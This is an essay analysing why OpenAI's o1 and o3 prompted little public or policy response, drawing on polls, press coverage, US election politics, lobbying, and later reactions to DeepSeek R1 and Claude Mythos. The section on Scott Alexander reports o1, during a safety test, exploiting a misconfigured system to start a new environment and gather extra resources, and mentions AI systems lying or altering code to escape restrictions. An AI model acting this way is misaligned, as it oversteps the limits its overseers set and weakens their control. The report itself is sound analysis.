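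Believing that AI progress has stalled is nearly the opposite of being used to rapid progress. People who are used to rapid progress expect more of it and aren't impressed when it comes, while people who think it has stalled expect little and should be surprised by a model like o3. Stories about a stall can therefore help explain why people weren't looking for an advance in December 2024, but not why anyone who heard about o3's scores and understood them would have been unimpressed.

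### Did the press ignore o3?

Garrison Lovely thought most people never heard about the advances. In TIME, he wrote that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after the announcement. The next day, in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, he made the stronger claim that most big news sites had not mentioned it at all. He also pointed to headlines in The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, WIRED and Bloomberg that suggested a slowdown, just as OpenAI was reporting the opposite. He did not say how many sites he had checked.

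Several large outlets did cover o3. Reuters' *OpenAI unveils 'o3' reasoning AI models in test phase* (2024) treated it as a sign of growing competition with Google. Axios' *OpenAI previews more advanced reasoning model* (2024) reported that people inside and outside the company were praising the scores as evidence that AI progress had not hit a wall. Goldman (2024) asked whether this was AGI in the headline of a Fortune article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*. The New York Times also ran a story, which Human Progress' *OpenAI's New AI Can Reason Through Math and Science Problems* quotes. The Star's *OpenAI unveils artificial intelligence that can 'reason' through math and science problems* (2024) ran the same text in Malaysia on 26 December.

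Lovely's milder claim may well be right, since there could be a handful of stories and still none on many sites. His stronger claim lacks support, and a Reuters story can appear on many sites. He was also writing less than three weeks after o3 was announced. ChatGPT's coverage was still far below its later level at the same point after its release, and its release did not fall on the Friday before Christmas, as o3's announcement did. The o3 announcement seems to have lacked a second wave of stories. Reporters could not spend an evening using the model, schools did not ban it, and no company could put it into a search engine in January.

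### "Nothing will ever seem scary"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the best-known argument for habituation within days of o1's release. His Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* ("Strawberry" was a nickname for o1) starts with an incident from OpenAI's safety tests. The testers had asked o1 to break into a protected file, but they had set up the test wrongly and the file was out of reach. The model found another badly configured part of the system and used it to start a new test environment that contained what it needed. OpenAI considered this harmless but noted that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal, as theorists of AI risk had long predicted capable systems would.

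Alexander didn't find the incident frightening either, since the testers had told a program to hack and it did. He was interested in how often an AI achievement stops seeming significant once it happens. People name something that would prove a machine intelligent, such as winning at chess or working out what a pronoun refers to. Then a machine does it, everyone sees how, and it no longer seems to prove anything. He thought the same was happening with danger, and concluded that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." In 2010 people would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to users, did things its makers didn't want, or altered its own code to escape a restriction. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these in some form, and each case looked like a bug or a quirk of the set-up.

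He did not think people were simply being foolish. It would have been a mistake to declare intelligence solved in the 1960s because ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, fooled some of its users. But he worried that if every case has a boring explanation, nobody can draw a red line that will still look like one when a model crosses it. That is a serious problem for any policy that waits for a clear warning before acting.

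The reaction to ChatGPT is a counterexample to Alexander's argument, since news coverage became more fearful after a real AI could suddenly hold a conversation and write a passable essay. His argument also works best for people who follow AI closely enough to learn why each alarming result was less alarming than it sounded. Someone who never heard about o1's behaviour in the test cannot have grown used to it. Alexander explains convincingly how experts and enthusiasts talk themselves out of being alarmed, but he offers little evidence about the public or Congress.

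### Small steps and large changes

OpenAI wanted people to get used to AI gradually. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 essay, Altman argued that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt, and put regulation in place. Releasing a series of steadily better models was part of this plan.

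A gradual approach can also prevent the shock that prompts regulation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model's ability could be measured on a single scale, and people react only when a new model is at least 15 points better than the last one they saw.

| Illustration | One large release | Eight small releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ability at the start | 20 | 20 |
| Ability at the end | 60 | 100 |
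| Size of each step | 40 | 10 |
| Releases that cause a reaction | 1 | 0 |

The total change is twice as large in the second case, yet nobody reacts, because each step is too small to impress people. Their standard stays the same throughout. With habituation, the standard would rise, so that even a 40-point step would no longer impress anyone.

The example depends on people seeing every release. Someone who tries only every third model sees steps of 30 points and reacts each time. Most of the public and most legislators are more like this occasional user than like the readers of Hacker News, so small improvements should dull their reactions less. A senator who last used a chatbot in 2023 and asked a good reasoning model a hard question in 2025 might have been quite startled.

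o1 and o3 were also probably more than small steps, since their gains on hard tests were large, even if everyday users saw little of them. The illustration therefore fits ordinary users' experience of o1 better than it fits what OpenAI had built.

### What surveys found from 2022 to 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans almost every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

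| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern had barely moved two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It then rose 14 points in less than eight months, while news coverage grew and officials began to act, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The August 2024 survey took place a month before the o1 preview, and the next one took place two months after o3's release. Concern changed by one point between the two surveys, which is too small a difference to mean anything.

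Americans' concern about AI stayed flat. If they had grown tired of the issue, concern should have fallen back towards its old level, so there is little sign here of the general loss of interest that Downs described. A narrower kind of habituation is still possible, in which each new model added nothing to people's concern because they had already made up their minds about AI. It is also possible that hardly anyone noticed the new models. To separate these possibilities, a pollster would have to ask people whether they had heard of o1 or o3 and what they thought of it, and none of these surveys included those questions.

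By June 2025, 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of a Pew survey, so a general lack of awareness does not explain the muted reaction to o1 and o3. Use was growing too. Pew Research Center found that about half of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, although it had changed the wording of the question. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share of daily users rose from 14% to 21%.

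Gallup's surveys with Bentley University found that both familiarity with AI and negative views of it had increased in every age group by 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The dip in 2024 fits the idea that people were getting used to AI around the time of o1, but it was much smaller than the rise that followed. Young adults became much more worried even though they use AI heavily and so should have been among the first to get bored with it. Pew Research Center also reports growing worry about job losses, which suggests that people respond more to what AI may do to them than to how well a new model scores on tests.

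By 2026 most Americans also thought that AI was moving too fast.

| Pollster | Date | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 2026 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | 64% | 8% |

The first row is from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, the second from YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026), and the third from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the differences between their results don't show a trend. But people who think AI is developing too fast evidently don't believe it has stalled. Any effect of the late-2024 stories that AI had hit a wall had either worn off by the time of these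 polls or never reached most of the public. The polls can't show which, because none of them dates from the months around o1 and o3.

A bigger gap in the surveys is that they don't measure salience. They all record what people think about AI once the interviewer has brought it up, but none has people rank it against prices, health care or immigration. Half the country can be concerned about AI for three years without many people writing to their representative about it or changing their vote, so a politician who looked only at the Pew figures could easily overestimate the demand for action.

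### From attention to official action

News coverage, public concern and official activity all rose within a few months in 2023. The order is consistent with each leading to the next, since coverage grew in January and February and most of the official steps came later. But Vicsek and colleagues point out that the news and policymakers influence each other. Reporters write about hearings and summits, and those articles then count as attention to AI. Some of the concern that Pew recorded in the summer of 2023 may have been a response to officials' own warnings.

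None of these data directly cover people in government after mid-2023, when Hatz and colleagues last surveyed local officials, so they cannot show whether officials tired of AI advances before the public did. The officials who mattered most for o1 and o3 were a few hundred people in Washington and a few state capitals. Several of them worked with the AI safety institutes or met company executives regularly. They may have been more like Alexander's readers than like the people in a national survey. If so, habituation could have affected them even if it did not change public opinion.

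Public concern about AI seems to be a poor predictor of federal policy. It was 52% about three months before Biden signed his executive order on AI, and 51% five months before Trump revoked it.

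## The political record: the 2024 election and the new administration

Public concern about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, yet federal policy reversed, so the reversal probably originated with the officials themselves. There are two explanations for their inaction over o1 and o3, which are easy to confuse because both fit the same few months. Officials may have been too busy with an election and a change of government, or the people who took power may have wanted something else from AI policy, in which case more time would not have led them to act.

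### The releases on the political calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2024 | Kamala Harris and Donald Trump debate |
| 12 September | OpenAI releases the o1 preview, 54 days before the election |
| 5 November | Trump wins the presidency |
| 5 December | OpenAI releases the full o1, 46 days before the inauguration |
| 20 December | OpenAI announces o3, 31 days before the inauguration |
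| 3 January 2025 | A new Congress begins |
| 20 January | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3, 86 days into Trump's term |

Congress had little opportunity to act on either model. Members left Washington in late September to campaign and came back in mid-November. By the time OpenAI announced o3, both chambers had passed the annual defence bill, to which members often attach other measures. On the day of the announcement, they were trying to avert a government shutdown. That Congress ended two weeks later and its unfinished bills lapsed, so it could hardly have passed a law in response to o3, whoever had won the election.

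Industry lobbying, along with the election calendar, seems to have held back AI legislation. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in September 2024, reported that neither chamber was likely to pass AI legislation before the election. Even the rules on fake images and audio that some members wanted in order to protect the election had stalled. Lawmakers and lobbyists saw the inaction as a success for the industry's lobbying, which suggests that more time alone would not have produced a law.

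### How little AI figured in the campaign

Transformer noted that AI came up once in the September debate, when Harris said that the United States had to win the race on AI and quantum computing. OpenAI released the o1 preview two days later, so neither candidate could have discussed it. Still, the single mention of AI suggests that neither expected the subject to win votes.

Trump's 92-minute convention speech in July mentioned AI once, to say how much electricity it would need, according to Fortune (2024). None of the twenty promises that opened the Republican Party's (2024) platform concerned AI, which got two sentences further down, between cryptocurrency and space. GZERO Media's *What do Democrats want for AI?* counted only three mentions in the Democratic platform, which included investment in research and jobs, and military technology.

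Taylor Swift may have reached more voters on AI than either candidate did. When she endorsed Harris, she said Trump's use of a deepfake of her had stirred up her fears about AI. That harm was easy to understand and unrelated to reasoning models.

This is direct evidence that AI had low political salience, which the opinion surveys could not measure. It doesn't show that the campaign pushed AI off the agenda, because nothing suggests that candidates would have talked much about frontier models in a quieter year.

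### Who was too busy?

The White House kept working on AI through the campaign, so it was not too busy for the subject in general. In the week of o1's release, it obtained new voluntary commitments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on AI-generated sexual abuse images, and it set up a task force on data centres. The draft reporting rule, the House committee's nine bills and the October security memorandum came in the same period.

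Elected officials may still have been too busy to start anything new. Staff had prepared most of these measures long before September, so a president or committee chair could approve them quickly. Responding to o1 would have meant asking what had changed, finding a proposal and building support for it, with an election less than eight weeks away. The American and British safety institutes did respond, but their staff were not standing for election and already had the job of testing models. Distraction is therefore a fairly good explanation for why elected officials began nothing in response to o1 in the autumn of 2024.

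The election does not explain the muted reaction in 2025 well. Trump signed his own order on AI three days after his inauguration, so the new administration was already acting on the subject in its first week. When o3 went on sale in April, the election was more than five months past. If officials had merely postponed the questions that o1 and o3 raised, the federal government could have taken them up then, but it did not.

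### A promise older than o1

Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order about nine months before OpenAI released the o1 preview. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, promising to cancel it on his first day and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In July 2024 Republicans put the promise in their platform, where they called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. They said they instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

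The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, supported the change and endorsed Trump that summer. On a podcast, Andreessen said he feared that the United States would hold itself back with onerous rules while China and others pressed ahead. He had also criticised the part of Biden's order that put AI systems under government scrutiny if they passed a threshold of computing power. Horowitz read out the platform's promise to repeal the order, called it a good plan, and said he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, was a former venture capitalist who told a Senate hearing in July that premature regulation would entrench the large companies already in the market.

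Members of the new coalition disagreed about AI. Elon Musk, who also endorsed Trump, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. In July 2024 it was unclear which of his supporters Trump would listen to. Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade association for software companies, told Fortune that month that Trump's first administration and Biden's had approached AI in quite similar ways. Trump had signed the first presidential order on AI, in 2019, and Biden's officials had kept his policies on trustworthy AI in government.

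Before o1 came out, the new coalition's members had already said they wanted less regulation, no censorship, and a lead over China. o3 was a large advance by an American company, which is what they wanted, so for them it was not a problem in Kingdon's sense.

### From the revocation to Paris

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, along with 77 other actions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it fifty-ninth. The stated reasons for the revocations concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but not AI. Trump also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda within 45 days, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI.

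Nothing in the list suggests that anyone considered the testing of advanced models before ending the duty to report it. Trump revoked the whole order, including its rules for frontier developers, as part of his predecessor's agenda. This reveals more about the reaction to o3 than a detailed argument against safety testing would have, because the new president could end the main federal policy on frontier AI without mentioning frontier AI, a month after OpenAI announced its most capable model.

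On 23 January, Trump replaced Biden's order with the *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*, which made it federal policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Trump did not name the policies that were supposedly holding AI back.

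Vance explained the administration's position to other governments at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said American AI would remain the world's standard and the United States wanted other countries as partners in using it. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship. He also said the administration would ensure that AI created jobs, since in his view it would never replace human beings.

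The Washington Times (2025) highlighted Vance's remark that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes a qualification that got less notice, that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". Vance also repeated his argument that restrictions help companies already in the lead, a common objection to the licensing system that Altman had proposed in 2023.

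Governments had had Bengio's note on o3 for 13 days when Vance spoke. He may never have read it, but he could have given the same speech knowing about o3 and having had time to consider it, because under his AI policy faster progress called for more power plants and chip factories.

### What the companies asked for

In 2023 the leaders of the main AI companies asked Washington for rules. Fifteen months after Altman told senators that regulation was essential, he was lobbying against California's SB 1047, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous for the United States.

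The institute presents this as opportunism, with the companies dropping their support for safeguards as power moved towards opponents of regulation. There is some truth in that, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when the presidential race was still open. A company can want some rules and oppose others without bad faith, and OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government rather than a state. Anthropic eventually gave SB 1047 hedged support, writing that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in September it endorsed two federal bills that would have given the American safety institute a basis in law. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies endorsed SB 1047 that month, so the companies were divided internally. Altman's record is harder to defend on the 2025 position, which conflicts with the federal licences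 he had himself suggested.

Lobbying grew over the same period. Axios (2025) compiled these figures from federal disclosures.

| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million |
| Amazon | $17.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Google | $12.0 million | $12.1 million |
| Microsoft | $9.0 million | $9.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95 million | $1.7 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.7 million |
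| Technology companies in total | $68 million | $85.6 million |

OpenAI's lobbying spending rose more than sixfold but was still a fourteenth of Meta's. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that it reached nearly $3 million in 2025, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee that year. Their gift was far larger than everything OpenAI had spent on federal lobbying up to then.

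The totals say little about frontier AI, because the companies also lobbied on children's safety, privacy, broadband and patents. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, spent $10.2 million in 2024, much of it presumably to stop a forced sale of the app. Counts of organisations that lobbied on AI in particular are more useful. The watchdog OpenSecrets found 460 in 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2022. For the whole of 2024 it found 648, up from a slightly revised 458, according to Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). (The article calls this a rise of 141%, but it is 41%.)

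The biggest proportional jump therefore came in the year after ChatGPT, when governments were starting to act. Most of these lobbyists wanted to persuade Congress that fears about AI were overblown and that it should not copy the EU. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who works on AI, said he had not yet heard anyone defend the European approach. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and prominent AI safety advocate, compared trying to answer the lobbyists to talking in the front row of a heavy metal concert. In 2023 Congress had learned about AI from hearings with scientists and chief executives who warned of its dangers, but by the time o1 came out, it was mostly hearing from industry lobbyists.

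### Changes of course before the election and abroad

Democrats had begun to change course too. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom in August 2024 to oppose SB 1047, citing its effect on California's "innovation economy". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also criticized the bill. The AI Now Institute sees a similar change inside the Biden administration. In a speech on 24 October, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the government's role largely as helping frontier AI companies in the competition with China. A planned public computing service for AI researchers was originally meant as a counterweight to the large companies, but the October memorandum presented it as a way to improve US competitiveness.

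France is the clearest case outside the United States. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, recounts that France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and called for self-regulation. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party, warned that the AI Act could kill the company.

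France turned against the rules it had proposed a year before Trump's election, and under the same French president. A strict version of the coalition explanation, based only on who holds office, would predict no such change. It would also fail to predict the continuity in Britain, where Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 but at first largely kept their commitments on AI safety. The explanation does better if the governing coalition includes the interest groups behind a government, as Kingdon and others argue it should. France by then had a domestic AI company to protect, which it had lacked when it proposed the rules. That counts as a change of coalition without an election, though a definition this broad risks counting every change of policy as a change of coalition.

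Worries about competitiveness were spreading elsewhere in Europe. In the week of o1's release, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on the EU's economy that criticised the AI Act. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm done by AI. After the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its remit.

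Statements by the G7, the group of large democratic economies, show how far the tone had moved. In 2023 its members drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. In 2024 they still discussed both risks and benefits. Their June 2025 statement was about AI and prosperity and did not include the word "safety". Because G7 leaders agree on such texts jointly, American objections alone could have kept the word out. The 2025 statement is therefore weaker evidence about what the other six wanted than France's decision in 2023.

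Kraus considers Trump's return the chief cause of the wider retreat, but also names competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. These three had been building since 2023. By the time OpenAI introduced a reasoning model, American and European governments were more interested in acquiring such technology than in restraining it.

### Did advocates act too early?

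One explanation is that advocates of frontier AI regulation made later action harder through their own campaign. Leicht (2024) made this argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published on 3 December, two days before the full o1 release and 17 days before the o3 announcement. He is a policy specialist who takes the risks seriously, so he was not arguing against regulation as such.

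He argued that ChatGPT opened a policy window before AI could do most of the things that worried safety advocates. They had to ask for rules against future dangers and justify them by describing those dangers vividly. Advocates usually hedged, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press reports. When evidence later suggested that current models added little to the risk of biological weapons, the people who had stressed that risk lost credibility. Such rules also impose paperwork immediately, while their benefit is the disasters they prevent.

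To save the EU's AI Act, safety advocates also had to side with a broad coalition of civil society groups that many conservatives disliked. In California, the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as self-interested resistance to AI. The campaign's opponents got to know one another and learned which arguments worked. Leicht doubted that the campaign had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. He thought advocates should have waited for the next political opportunity and meanwhile concentrated on building institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which had gained expertise while provoking little opposition.

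If he is right, o1 came at a bad time, because it received OpenAI's first "medium" rating for biological risk, a danger that, by his account, some officials felt they had heard too much about. No official is on record as dismissing o1 for that reason, so this remains an inference. His claim about politicisation has firmer support. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the Republican promise an unsurprising "backlash" to an overzealous order, according to the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards in line with what he called Biden-era censorship.

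The best reply is that the opposition would have formed anyway. The causes Kraus lists do not depend on what safety advocates did. France joined the opposition because it now had an AI company of its own, and investors who wanted light regulation in 2024 would probably have wanted it even if nobody had drafted SB 1047. Republicans mostly objected to the parts of Biden's order they saw as left-wing social policy, which labour and civil rights groups had pressed for. Waiting would also have had a drawback, since without the burst of activity in 2023 there might have been no American institute to test o1.

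Events since then have partly supported Leicht. The American safety institute, founded just after Biden signed his order, outlasted it, though with a new name and less focus on safety, so institutions did prove more durable than rules. But he also expected the opponents of SB 1047 to be more effective the next time, and Newsom signed SB 53 less than ten months after Leicht wrote. The newer law requires much less of developers, which may be why it passed. Leicht conceded that his case weakens if AI's dangers arrive in a sudden jump, or if 2023 was the only chance. In the second case, he wrote, advocates should if anything have pushed harder.

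After the Paris summit, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it, some of whom also made a case for caution. By early 2025 politicians knew more but overestimated their knowledge, so they had less use for briefings. This differs from ordinary habituation, because an official who felt well informed could fail to react to o3 without having lost interest in AI.

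### Party support for AI development

Voters also divided along party lines around this time. Since 18 April 2024, the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones has asked eleven new American adults every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) scores the answers from −3 to +3 and reports results from 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026.

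From December 2024 onwards, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones speculates about three possible reasons. People may look more kindly on a powerful technology when their own party is about to control the government. Musk's growing association with AI may also have put Democrats off, and the technology's increasing commercialisation may have appealed to Republicans. OpenAI announced o3 in the same month, but there is no obvious reason why its test scores would appeal to one party more than the other.

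The party result is based on only eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, before Jones divides them by party. They come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, so they are not a fully representative sample. The series also began only seven months before the election, and it measures approval of AI development rather than support for regulation. It cannot show that voters influenced officials, and Trump had promised to revoke the order a year before the party averages crossed.

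The overall trend is more relevant to o1 and o3. In Jones's best fit of two straight lines, support for AI development rises by about 0.4 points a year until 18 April 2025, then falls by about one point a year. OpenAI released o1 and announced o3 while support was rising, so the series gives no sign that either alarmed the public. The turning point falls two days after OpenAI released o3, but this is almost certainly a coincidence. The date has a standard error of 19 days, few people would have formed a view of the model within 48 hours, and Jones found the date by searching the data for a break. By the last month of the series, average support was 0.46, about half its level at the start, and the administration had kept to its course as support fell.

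### If Harris had won

Any answer to this question is conjecture. Harris had a record on AI but no detailed plan. In London in November 2023, just after Biden signed his executive order on AI, she suggested that a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She wanted policy to address present harms as well as catastrophic ones, and she rejected the idea that protecting the public meant giving up innovation. Her party's platform promised investment, and in the debate she spoke of winning the AI race.

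If Kamala Harris had won, she would probably have kept Biden's order, since she had presented it to the world as the American approach. OpenAI would then still have had to report its safety tests of o3, if the model's training was large enough to trigger the requirement. The Commerce Department could have finished the reporting rule it had drafted in September. The safety institute would probably have kept its name and mandate, and the vice president would not have gone to Paris to dismiss AI safety.

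It is much less likely that Harris would have responded to o3 as Biden had to ChatGPT. The best guide to what her administration would have done is the Biden administration's last four months, after o1's release. It tested the model, continued with measures already in preparation and put more emphasis on data centres and competition with China, but it proposed nothing new because of o1. Harris might well have faced a Republican Senate, and a new law would have needed votes from Republicans, who had just campaigned against Biden's order. Some Democrats had also opposed SB 1047. Leicht remarked that hardly any Democrats had campaigned on their record of regulating AI or protested much when Vance rejected it in Paris, so Harris would have been under little pressure from her own party to go further.

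A Harris victory would thus have affected the survival of the rules made in 2023 more than the reaction to o1 and o3. The federal government dismantled those rules, and put nothing comparable in their place during 2025, because a new coalition had taken office. But o1 had already drawn little policy reaction in the autumn of 2024, when the old coalition was still in office and had o1's safety report.

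## Comparison with DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos

Governments reacted within days to two later models, which help separate the effects of some conditions that coincided in late 2024. On 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as capable as o1 that anyone could use for free. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public.

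### A free reasoning model from China

R1 was much easier to appreciate than o1. DeepSeek put it in a free app that showed the model's intermediate steps, which OpenAI hid. A user who gave it a riddle could watch it try an answer, find a mistake and start again. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the files needed to run it on one's own computer, so no government could withdraw it.

By 27 January, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's US chart of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on computing for the final training run of the model R1 was built on, and investors began to doubt that AI companies would need as many expensive chips as expected. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lost $600 billion in market value that day, according to Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025). That evening, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for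 American industry.

Officials reacted to R1 much faster than they had to ChatGPT. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on 24 January, four days after R1's release. On 29 January Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped lead the 2023 hearing with Altman, introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. Texas banned the app from state government devices two days later. Australia banned it from federal government devices on 4 February, and that week a Democrat and a Republican in the US House introduced a bill to do the same in the United States.

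These measures were about user data on Chinese servers, possible influence by the Chinese government, and trade. Most would have made as much sense for a much weaker Chinese chatbot. None required any developer to test a reasoning model for dangerous abilities, although there was an argument for doing so. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, said in early February that R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's tests of whether models give out information useful for making biological weapons. A legislator who wanted to make a safety case against R1 could have started with that claim.

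Chatham House observed that R1 had also revived doubts about strict American limits on chip exports, since DeepSeek had built a strong model with relatively few advanced chips. Supporters of the limits replied that DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the rules tightened, and would have done even better with more. Both sides were arguing about how to stay ahead of China and said little about whether anyone should check what reasoning models could do.

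### Free access, Chinese origin and the market fall

These three possible causes of the reaction arrived in the same week, but other releases had only some of them. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, 11 days after R1. It was as easy to try as DeepSeek's app, and it led to no bans or bills. DeepSeek had released V3, the model R1 was built on, on 26 December 2024, and its report already gave the low training cost. V3 was also Chinese, but few Americans used it and officials mostly ignored it. Neither free access nor Chinese origin seems to have been enough on its own to cause the reaction.

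The Navy issued its instruction three days before share prices fell, so the fall cannot explain it, though it probably explains why the president commented. Most likely, the app's popularity made a Chinese model a practical problem for agencies whose staff were installing it, and the market fall then brought DeepSeek to the attention of people who had never heard of it. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek on 30 January over personal data, as it had against ChatGPT in 2023.

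R1 is therefore mixed evidence on why o1 and o3 drew so little reaction. Public attention returned as soon as a reasoning model was free and people could watch it work. That supports the product-moment explanation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had tired of AI. But officials responded mainly to where the model came from. The looser coalition explanation predicts this, because well before R1, Trump's supporters had made clear that they wanted to stay ahead of China but had shown no interest in testing models.

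### Mythos: officials first, the public later

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix such flaws before anyone else built a similar model.

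The main steps in Washington took less than ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos; the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair meet bank chiefs |
| 5 May | 28 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the government |
| 21 May | 44 | The White House calls off the signing of an executive order |
| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs the order |
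| 12 June | 66 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Anthropic's newest models |

The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to make sure they knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Many were already in Washington for another event, so the meeting was easier to arrange than "summoned" suggests. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on the record, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

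Bessent and Powell can hardly have been responding to public excitement. A leak had revealed the model's existence in late March, but Anthropic had also been discussing its hacking abilities with officials before the announcement. In Birkland's account, officials and the public typically learn of a focusing event at the same time, but here some officials knew more than the public from the start.

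By early May, the White House was considering a review of new models before release. Its staff briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, while other officials were trying to get the model for government agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

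Some officials were interested in testing AI models before Mythos came out. The White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them, and a source told Axios, in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, that this work had started before Mythos's release. The plan concerned the government's own purchases and was separate from the review of new models that Trump later ordered.

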